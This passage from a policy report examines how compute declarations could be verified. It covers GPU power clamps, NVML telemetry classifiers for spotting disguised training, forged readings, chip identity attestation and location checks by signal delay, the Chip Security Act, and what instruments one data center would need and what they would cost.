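But the signature check requires more access, since inspectors would have to return after every major change to the models or software. That may be manageable for a company that serves only a few of its own models. A cloud provider would have to obtain a declaration and a recording for every kind of job its tenants run, and Kimpson did not test how this burden grows with the number of workloads. A classifier could run at a cloud provider's site without anyone seeing the tenants' code, which may be a reason to accept its errors.

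A feed could also combine the signature check with a classifier. The operator would declare its workloads, the signature check would confirm them window by window, and the classifier would give a first indication of what any unexplained window contained. Nobody has tested this combination. The classifier could also help the verifier notice a faulty reference, since detecting training when the signature check found no mismatch would be a reason to look again.

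### From one card to a cluster

Both experiments measured a single GPU. A frontier training run uses thousands, and the exchange of data between them would change the current in ways that neither experiment recorded. Kimpson's operator also did not adapt its evasion to the detector, and Kimpson's tests left out the strategy on which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had performed worst.

The wiring also differs. A clamp on the power cable misses the current that a card draws through its slot. In NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, the GPUs take their power from a shared board and have no individual cables to clamp. A verifier could clamp the board's supply and record the combined current of all eight GPUs, but Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs. If one GPU were training while the other seven answered requests, its optimizer updates would be much fainter in the combined signal.

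Kimpson and colleagues developed their tracker for a whole site's power because they expect agreements will rarely allow access this close to the chips.

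## Classifying workloads from a GPU's own management counters

Fitting clamps requires visiting every server, but operators of large clusters already collect their GPUs' telemetry to find faulty or wasteful jobs. Automated declarations based on this telemetry would need no new equipment in the racks, but every reading would pass through the operator's software before reaching the verifier.

### What the counters report

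NVML comes with the GPU's driver. Any program on the server can call it, and a command-line tool, nvidia-smi, prints much the same values. On every NVIDIA GPU generation since 2016 it provides at least nine readings:

- GPU utilization, the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all
- memory utilization, the share of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory
- the amount of memory in use
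- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
- the traffic to and from the rest of the server (two readings)

GPU utilization is easy to misread, because a chip that runs one tiny program without a pause shows 100 percent. Operators who want to know how hard the chip is calculating can use a second NVIDIA tool, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads counters inside the processor. One of them gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are busy. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, turn it into an estimate of the chip's output:

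$$\text{share of peak speed} \approx \text{tensor-core activity} \times \frac{\text{clock speed}}{\text{maximum clock speed}}$$

In controlled tests on the H100 and GB200, the corrected estimate came within 2 percentage points of the true figure. Across 608 production training jobs, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the training software's own figures. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the software's figures. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 percent of peak speed while the hardware counters showed 26 percent, because the software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design.

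NVIDIA's engineers built this tool for efficiency, but it also supplies the average utilization that the European Commission's chip-hour method needs. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so reaching the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 14 million GPU-hours at 20 percent of peak and 5.6 million at 50 percent. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20 percent for training on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters. The counters give a share of peak speed in whatever number format the job uses, so converting that share into operations also requires knowing the format, since an H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak.

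Only a fifth of the workloads on those clusters reported their own efficiency, because each team had to add the reporting to its code. The hardware counters covered all of them without code changes or slowdown.

### How accurate the power readings are

*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation specified accuracy within 5 watts, but the error grew with the load and was usually within 5 percent, which is 35 watts for an H100 at full power. Each GPU's percentage error was nearly constant, so comparisons between two jobs on the same GPU were reliable.

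The errors followed no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. If they are independent, they largely cancel across a big site. The total for 1,024 H100s drawing 717 kilowatts would then be uncertain by about one kilowatt.

A second problem is that the A100's sensor measured only 25 milliseconds of every 100. The researchers found this by switching a GPU between high and low load in step with the sensor's updates, which came every 100 milliseconds. A sensor that averaged over the whole interval would show a steady middle value, as a gaming GPU's did, but the A100's reading swung up and down. They fitted a model to the swings to work out how much of each interval the sensor measured. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over one second.

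Later work has refined this picture but has not settled it. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that instant readings still change only about 10 times a second. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes an NVML function that returns a history of power values 20 milliseconds apart on an H100, though the spacing doesn't show how much of each interval the sensor measures. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) still works with a 5 percent error.

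Researchers disagree about NVML's energy counter, a running total in thousandths of a joule. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to power readings because one-second averages blur short phases of work. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that on the A100 and H100 the counter has the same measurement gap as the power sensor, and that correcting for the gap can change energy figures by an average of 35 percent.

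That 35 percent comes from tests in which Yang and colleagues repeated short programs many times. The errors were largest when the program's rhythm matched the sensor's, and fell sharply when the researchers inserted small delays to break the match. A declaration covers days or months, over which a real job's rhythm drifts, so the 5 percent error probably matters more for a feed.

### Nine counters, once a second

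Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine NVML readings are enough to recognize training. They recorded each one every second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

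The method splits the readings into 30-second windows and reduces each window to 166 numbers, including averages, spreads, how regularly a reading repeats, and how memory use changes at the start of a job. A random forest of 400 trees then labels each window as training or not. Because the readings are taken once a second, the forest has to rely on patterns slower than a training iteration and on combinations of readings.

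A fixed rule would not have been enough to identify training. The researchers ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in each. For 101 of them, the ratio was in the range typical of training, and the ratio for prompt reading matched that of training almost exactly. Prompt reading was also the workload that a transferred classifier mislabeled in Kimpson's tests with the clamp.

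The forest correctly classified 98.2 percent of windows from held-out runs. It identified 98.9 percent of windows from training workloads and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the other windows as training. Accuracy was nearly the same with five-second windows.

A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent is high for continuous use. A GPU that never trains would produce about 88 false flags a day, and a site with 1,024 such GPUs would produce about 90,000. If one GPU in a hundred is training, only about a quarter of the flags at any moment are correct. Repeated observation helps if the errors are scattered, but some non-training workloads may always resemble training, and the classifier would keep flagging them.

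The classifier transferred well to new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It made no mistakes on eight of the nine and was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the other, the B200. This test may be easier than it sounds, because the other GPUs had probably run many of the same workloads. An early version averaged 97.6 percent accuracy when the researchers held back one ordinary workload at a time.

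The choice of training chip also mattered. A classifier trained on a single data-center GPU model stayed above 90 percent on other data-center models, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50 percent on them. A verifier would therefore want training examples from several data-center chips. Collecting them takes little compute, since the entire experiment took about 117 GPU-hours.

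### Detection rates for disguised training

The researchers also played five rounds of a game in which one side disguised training and the other retrained the classifier on the results. A classifier that had learned only from open training did badly, and missed one disguise completely. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had examples of. The harder test left out one family of disguises at a time:

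| Disguise absent from the classifier's examples | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Several GPUs in one server | 99.6–100% |
| One GPU, without knowledge of the classifier | 59–100%, average about 94% |
| One GPU, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The first row is the most relevant to frontier training because that training needs thousands of GPUs, and GPUs that train together exchange data in ways that also show up in their readings. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, and nobody knows whether the rate holds for a cluster.

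The last row depends on keeping the classifier secret. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew everything about their site-level tracker, while Rahman and Tajdari treat an operator's knowledge of their classifier as a disaster. Before they retrained it, an evader who knew the classifier could escape detection up to 94 percent of the time. Since they have released it, a regulator would need to train a private version. That may work for a domestic agency, but under a treaty, an accused state would want to see how the classifier produced its result, and showing this would help the state evade it next time.

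The 43 percent average also doesn't show which windows the classifier misses. If it misses them at random, it will catch a run that lasts for days, but if it misses some variants of a disguise entirely, longer observation won't help.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding training would be too expensive at frontier scale, because processing the same text takes about three times as much energy in training as in inference. They report no measured slowdown for any disguise, so their claim has weaker support than the losses of 28 to 69 percent that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. They also did not test disguises written below the level of the usual training software, chips from other makers, or inference that serves many users at once. The lack of tests on multi-user inference matters most for false alarms, because large inference sites constantly run that workload.

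### Forged and replayed readings

All of these rates assume that the readings are genuine. An operator has full control of the server from the driver onward, so it could send invented values, or record a week of real inference and replay it while the chips train. Replayed readings would look realistic because a real chip produced them.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a chip would need before a verifier could rely on their classifier against an operator:

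- a path for reading the counters that the server's administrator cannot alter
- a signature on each reading, made with a key inside the hardware, plus a fresh random number from the verifier so that old readings do not pass as new ones
- proof that the monitoring program itself is the approved version

No shipping GPU is known to provide all three. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) states that commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no tamper-evident record of use, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still described the protective hardware as something to build.

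The H100 has a confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's work from the server's owner, and NVIDIA's recent chips can also sign a statement of their identity. Neither feature certifies that a power or utilization reading is true. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken the confidential mode cheaply, and that NVIDIA does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks. That limit is tolerable for a customer worried about a dishonest cloud employee, but an operator under a treaty owns the building and can take the chip apart.

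A verifier could check the chip's reported power against a separate meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on one desktop computer with a cheap smart plug. For ordinary work, each extra watt NVML reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The wall reading normally exceeded the GPU's reported power by 68 to 80 watts, but the gap grew to 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. NVML doesn't record the main processor's work, so the wall reading was itself evidence of a disguise.

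The comparison is looser on servers. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports average errors of 28 to 44 percent for predictions of a whole system's energy from NVML's figures alone. This check would expose a server reported as idle while it trains at full power. It would not expose replayed inference readings with about the same average power as the real workload, unless the verifier's meter were fast enough to compare its record with the reported readings second by second.

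### Probes that assume a dishonest host

In a scheme by Monfared and colleagues, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle over the network instead of reading its counters, then checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU busy with other work responds late.

Researchers tried four kinds of puzzle on an H100 and an older chip, the T4. Three keep the processor calculating: a search for numbers that meet a random condition, large matrix multiplications, and a chain of steps that the chip can't do in parallel. The puzzles took longer to solve when a language model ran on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But these puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow the customer's work.

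The fourth puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then, at unpredictable intervals of at most two minutes, requests a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. This test hardly slows other work, but it takes up most of the chip's memory, so an operator running large models would not accept it.

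Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or miss rates, and the probes show only how busy a chip is, so a delay could come from inference as easily as from training. The probes could be more useful for checking the declared number of idle chips, which power readings handle badly. An operator who claims that 30,000 of its GPUs are switched on but idle could prove it by having them all respond at once. The verifier would have to send the puzzles simultaneously because the probes can identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip, and one idle GPU could otherwise respond in place of another.

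### Profilers

At the other extreme, a profiler records in detail what each small program on the GPU does. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler to check the size of a model during inference. According to the project's code page (sept-usc), one use is to check that a cloud service is running a model at least as large as it claims. In the tests, the claimed size was 25 percent above or below the real one. *Wave* does not detect training.

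Rahman and Tajdari put the profiler's overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a profiled job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow to run continuously, but spot checks are conceivable. Profiling ten seconds' worth of work every hour would take two to nine minutes.

DCGM's counters fall between NVML and a profiler. They give more detail than the nine NVML readings and add no measurable overhead to the job. Rahman and Tajdari expect that adding them would improve detection. Neither DCGM nor a profiler would solve the trust problem, because both also run on the operator's server.

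### A cloud provider and its tenant

Forged readings are much less of a concern when the party under suspicion rents the GPU instead of owning it. A cloud provider that controls the host can read the counters itself, because the tenant controls only its own programs. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates then apply without any new hardware. But tenants who rent whole servers often install their own operating system and driver, so the provider has to rely on the server's management processor or the power strip instead.

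Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use compute providers much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would identify their customers, keep records of use, verify some of what customers report and, in some cases, cut them off. Heim and colleagues noted that providers already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They thought these data were probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and to recognize large-scale training, but they listed resistance to evasion as an open problem. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment partly addresses that problem.

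A provider could protect its tenants' business by sending a regulator only a label, such as "training, 4 million GPU-hours", and keeping the readings to itself. A tenant could still divide a run among several providers, so the regulator would have to add up the reports from all of them.

The arrangement is weakest for the largest developers. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at the big cloud companies or with their close partners. A company that trains models in its own data centers is both tenant and provider, so a regulator who relied on its telemetry would be trusting the same company that trains the models.

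### A state and a foreign operator

Under a treaty between rivals, the operator may also have its government's help. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between such states, requires that both sides trust the tracking of chips. The draft does not cover data centers that a government and its companies build without the verifier's knowledge, which it treats as a more political than technical problem.

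At a declared site, unprotected telemetry is part of the operator's declaration and needs checking like the rest of it. It could still save inspectors work, because an operator who sends second-by-second readings commits itself to a detailed account. Inspectors could then compare that account with readings from their own clamps or meters on a random sample of servers, instead of equipping the whole site.

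## Vendor fleet software, signed chip identities and location checks

NVIDIA has a free product that turns telemetry into a chip-by-chip list. It announced the product in December 2025 and released it in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The product began as a tool for finding faulty GPUs, but since November 30, 2026, NVIDIA has also promoted it as a way to combat chip smuggling. NVIDIA's newer chips can cryptographically sign their entries in the list, whereas plain NVML readings are unsigned.

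### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard, either worldwide or by "compute zone" (a group of servers in one location). In its first announcement, NVIDIA said that the service is optional, that the software can read a GPU's settings but not change them, and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

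The fields in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* cover much of the hardware information in a compute declaration. The agent reports each GPU's product name, memory size, serial number and unique identifier, and each server's public internet address and last restart time. There is no field for the chip's owner, the tenant or the building.

A feed could draw on this list without anyone filing a form, because other programs can fetch the data through a public interface described in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The agent is open source, and NVIDIA (2026) documents how it can also send its readings directly to other programs. A verifier could use that route to keep the data out of NVIDIA's cloud.

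At first, only the operator and NVIDIA had access to the list. NVIDIA now plans to require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). When the Bureau of Industry and Security inspects such a company, NVIDIA would use the tool to confirm which chips the company has and where they are. NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It hasn't given a start date either (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

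The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch counts, and fewer than the first cluster at Colossus 2 contains.

### How a chip proves its identity

The operator's own driver supplies the serial number, so an operator could forge it. A digital signature is much harder to forge. It depends on a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. A GPU proves its identity in five steps:

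1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip and issues a certificate that links the matching public key to it.
2. The party that wants proof sends a random number, so that the chip can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration, then signs the measurements together with the random number.
4. The agent forwards the signed report to NVIDIA's attestation service. The service checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA produces for each firmware release.
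5. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears in the operator's inventory.

Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware responded that day. It doesn't prove that the operator checked every chip on the site, that the chip is where the operator claims, or that the power and utilization readings sent alongside it are true. The verifier would also need NVIDIA's manufacturing records, or a signed report that includes the serial number, to be sure the key and serial number belong to the same chip.

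Fleet Intelligence can list chips of the H100's generation but checks signatures only on the two newer generations, Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin. The 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 could therefore appear in an inventory only as unsigned entries. This limit comes from the software, since the H100 also has a factory-installed key and can sign reports.

NVIDIA installs the keys, issues the certificates and runs the checking service. An American export official may accept that arrangement, but a Chinese verifier would be relying on an American company to vouch for its own customers. Independent software could check the signatures, but the verifier would still have to trust that NVIDIA had put each key in only one chip.

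Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the private key the main security problem. An operator who extracted the key could ship the chip elsewhere and use an ordinary computer to respond in its place.

The difficulty of extracting a chip's key depends on who attempts it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) expects companies to attack mainly through software, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A state's laboratories could open a chip and probe its circuits, but Ansari thinks they could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory. Each stolen key can hide only one chip, so hiding 10,000 chips would take 10,000 extractions. That protection would disappear if someone found an easy shortcut, as researchers did for the H100's confidential-computing mode.

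Ansari therefore proposes tamper evidence as the standard, as in nuclear inspections. A state might still break into its own chips, but inspectors should be able to find the traces.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A signed reply can also limit how far away the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a "landmark server" at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. If the exchange takes time $t$ and the chip needs at least $t_{chip}$ to produce the signature, the distance $d$ satisfies:

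$$d \le \frac{c\,(t - t_{chip})}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose an operator declares a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's signed answer 6 milliseconds after sending a challenge. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 traveling there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the realistic limit is nearer 400, but a cautious verifier would use 600 in case the operator has a faster radio link. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there.

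The same reply does not show that the chip is in Johor, because the 600-kilometer circle includes Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia. More landmark servers would narrow the area. But each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometers to the distance limit, so slow or variable signing would make the check much weaker.

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The verifier therefore needs trusted servers near every declared site, including sites in the interior of large countries. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

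Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Singapore and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, are about that far apart, so even a very good check could confuse the two countries. It would also miss a move from a declared building to an undeclared one across town. An accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough for export control, which mostly needs to establish that a chip isn't in China, but timing can't confirm the individual sites named in a compute declaration, only the region.

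NVIDIA's own location method is less clear. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the method times communication between customers' systems and NVIDIA's servers, locating a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. NVIDIA had not formally confirmed this at the time. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also reports that the tool uses telemetry and communication delay, which is compatible with NVIDIA's claim that its GPUs have no hardware tracker.

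The reliability of the location check depends on whether the chip produces its signature during the timed exchange. If NVIDIA times only the connection to the operator's agent, the operator could put a relay server in Johor to answer quickly while GPUs in Shenzhen sign their daily reports with no time limit. According to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA has not said how it will verify locations in audits.

Isolated clusters, such as military ones, can't answer servers on the public internet. An operator could export a list from such a cluster and hand it over, but the verifier couldn't time the replies.

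### Which functions current chips have

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Function | On chips sold today | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and firmware report | Yes, on the H100 and later chips | Near-term using existing features; requires R&D to resist a state |
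| Counters of calculations, memory traffic and power | Yes, but firmware can access them | Requires R&D as a trusted meter of computation |
| Location by signal delay | The signed identity exists; the timing needs outside servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Registry of individual chips | Serial numbers exist; the registry has to be built | Near-term |
| Remote shut-off | No | Requires R&D |

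Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. NVIDIA's mandate came more than seven months later and supports the near-term rating for location checks, although nobody outside the company has shown how well its method works.

Identity checks are useful sooner than a trusted on-chip meter because the keys are already inside millions of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips in use had one. If chip makers started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2035.

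### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to track the location of exported GPUs. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and the commerce secretary may waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

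The committee's text requires a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of the law taking effect. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware, or periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators can move chips away before a scheduled audit, and argues that the law should call for random or short-notice visits. The word "periodic" would still allow surprise visits, and much would depend on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

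The bill is not yet law. The Senate added it to its annual defense bill, and House and Senate leaders agreed to keep it in the final version. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3, 2026, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump will have to sign nearly anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. As of November, the administration had not endorsed the measure (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

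Eastland describes the latest text as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Software like Fleet Intelligence might meet that requirement, which may be part of why NVIDIA now promotes it.

Supporters of the bill argue that smuggled American chips are speeding up China's AI development. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited three people whom prosecutors charged in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. His claim is hard to reconcile with the charges, or with a Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, which found that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had reached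 China in three months.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, warns that buyers of AI chips may turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. It cites Congress's 1998 decision to put satellites under weapons-export rules, after which foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The satellite example is relevant to cost, but NVIDIA's own mandate weakens the claim that the mechanisms may be infeasible.

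**Chinese authorities.** Beijing worries that a chip that can report its location may also let foreigners spy on it or switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Parameter also reports that Beijing warned the company. NVIDIA has publicly denied having kill switches or backdoors in its chips, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm this.

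Even with strict rules, the Act would do little for an international compute declaration, because it covers chips sent to other countries and most of the largest clusters in Epoch's data are in the United States. NVIDIA's mandate has the same gap. A treaty partner would want the same signed inventory from American sites, but no law or company policy would require one.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip over the internet, so the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access matters. Another measure in the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would tighten limits on remote access by Chinese companies and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

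### From serial numbers to a declaration

Signed identities could supply the chip model, count and serial numbers for a declaration. Suppose a site has 128 servers with eight B200s each, and NVIDIA's delivery records list the 1,024 serial numbers. Each day the feed requests a signature from each chip, checks the signatures and records the results. It copies the model from the product name, counts the different serial numbers that passed, and attaches the list. If the operator ships half the servers abroad on July 1, the next day's feed contains 512 serial numbers, and the verifier knows which chips to ask about.

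Serial numbers would also prevent double counting, since a cloud company and its tenant might both enroll the same GPU.

A chip that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or on its way to another country. Large sites always have some chips under repair, so an agreement would need a rule for missing reports, such as requiring an explanation after a week and a physical check after a month. Inspectors could ask to see a specific chip by its serial number, which is quicker than counting a whole hall.

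### Chips that never report

A chip enters the inventory only if the operator adds it. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the operator clicks a button to add a server, then downloads and installs the agent. If the site above had 1,200 GPUs and the operator installed the agent only on servers holding 1,024 of them, the other 176 would not appear. Every signature in the declaration would be valid, but the count would be about 15 percent too low.

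Signatures make it hard for an operator to claim chips it doesn't have, but they don't stop it from leaving chips out. A signed and timed reply works well against smuggling because a smuggler has to pretend that exported chips are still in Malaysia. A state evading a limit on computing power instead wants to appear to own fewer chips than it does, which fleet software was never designed to detect.

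The best remedy is a list of chips compiled independently of the operator. If chip makers reported every serial number they sold, a registry could subtract the chips that had responded to identity checks and those that inspectors had confirmed as destroyed, leaving the chips still unaccounted for. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make advanced chips as of 2023, so such a list is more practical than it would be for most goods.

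The registry would still be missing chips sold before it began, unless their owners enrolled them, and chips from makers outside the agreement. Sales records also become outdated when chips are resold. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company in a third country, which then disappears. The registry would show which 10,000 chips had stopped reporting, but not where they were.

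Unreported chips are easier to find in a declared building than at a hidden site. Inspectors can read serial numbers off the servers and look for any missing from the feed, and the chips' electricity use would show up on a meter. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers and large collections of chips spread across many places as a separate problem, for which they look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Scattered chips matter because, according to Scher and Thiergart, distributed training could let sites with only about 5,000 chips each work together on a large run.

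## What one site would have to install and which report lines it could fill

The example site has a 100-megawatt supply and 50,000 H100s. The chips are in 6,250 eight-chip servers, four to a rack, filling 1,563 racks in 196 rows. The site would draw about 95 megawatts at the manufacturer's ratings, after adding Epoch's 14 percent for networking and storage and applying a PUE of 1.3. It has two grid connections, four groups of generators and one battery system. A hypothetical agreement requires the operator to give a foreign verifier a compute declaration, and the verifier wants instruments to supply as much of it as possible.

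### The equipment at each level

Baker and colleagues do not price the sensors they propose, so every price in this table is a rough estimate for commercial instruments and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Installation and sealed enclosures would cost extra.

| Level | Device | Number | Owner | Estimated price each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, generators, batteries | Revenue-grade energy meter | 7 | Verifier, beside the utility's or operator's meter | $2,000–6,000 | $14,000–42,000 |
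| Grid, generators, batteries | Fast power-quality meter | 7 | Verifier | $5,000–15,000 | $35,000–105,000 |
| Rows of racks and cooling circuits | Submeter, 10 readings a second | 216 | Verifier | $1,000–3,000 | $0.2–0.6 million |
| Racks | Power strips that measure each outlet | 1,563 racks | Operator | $500–2,000 per rack | $0.8–3.1 million |
| Sampled GPU power supplies | Current probe and digitizer | 44 | Verifier | $1,000–5,000 | $44,000–220,000 |
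| Servers | Telemetry and identity software | 6,250 servers | Operator | Free software | Staff time |
| Doors, rows and meter rooms | Sealed camera | 400 | Verifier | $300–1,500 | $0.1–0.6 million |

The verifier's own devices would cost between $0.4 million and $1.6 million. Rack strips, which many operators already have, would bring the total to at most $4.7 million. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, which puts the chips at this site at $1.5 billion. The equipment would cost at most about 0.3 percent of that.

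For the fast meters, sampling rate matters more than precision. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the power fluctuations of an inference site were about 10,000 times stronger than the meter's noise in the frequency range their tracker searches. The tracker needs two readings a second, so the ten in the table leave a margin. The row submeters sit between the site's batteries and the servers, so they record the load before the batteries smooth it.

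Outlet metering is necessary because a rack's total power doesn't show how many of its servers are working. Based on power draws measured at Brookhaven, two H100 servers training a language model beside two idle ones would draw 19.6 kilowatts, close to the 18.7 that four servers doing light work would draw. Baker and colleagues suggest a meter on the power distribution unit of each server, partly for this reason. The operator's power strips can supply those readings, and the verifier can check their sum against its own row meters.

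If the operator hides a training run on 5,000 of the 50,000 chips, or a tenth of the servers, the chance that $n$ randomly placed probes all miss it is $0.9^n$, which falls below 1 percent at 44 probes. Getting the same odds for a run on 500 chips would take about 460 probes. The calculation fails if the operator knows which servers have probes and trains on the others. Inspectors would therefore have to move the probes at random, shutting down a server each time they fit one.

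Each probe would go on the power supply of the board that a server's eight GPUs share. Nobody has tested this placement. Baker and colleagues think that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigned servers with a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

### Seals, calibration and access

The verifier worries that the operator will tamper with the devices, and the operator worries that they will spy on it or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design for each device. The operator would watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The verifier would put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and inspectors would return to examine some of them. Sealed cameras would cover the enclosures and the doors through which chips could leave.

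Large energy meters usually read a high-voltage line through instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage down and often belong to the utility or the operator. A false transformer ratio would make every reading wrong even if the meter's seal were intact, so the verifier would have to test and seal the transformers as well. The verifier would calibrate each meter before installation and compare it with a portable reference instrument on later visits. Inspectors would test the probes by having the server run a known training job.

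Each of the verifier's devices would contain a private key and use it to sign each reading and its timestamp, so an old recording could not pass as a new one. Signed readings from the operator's rack power strips or server software would be weaker evidence, because the operator holds the signing keys.

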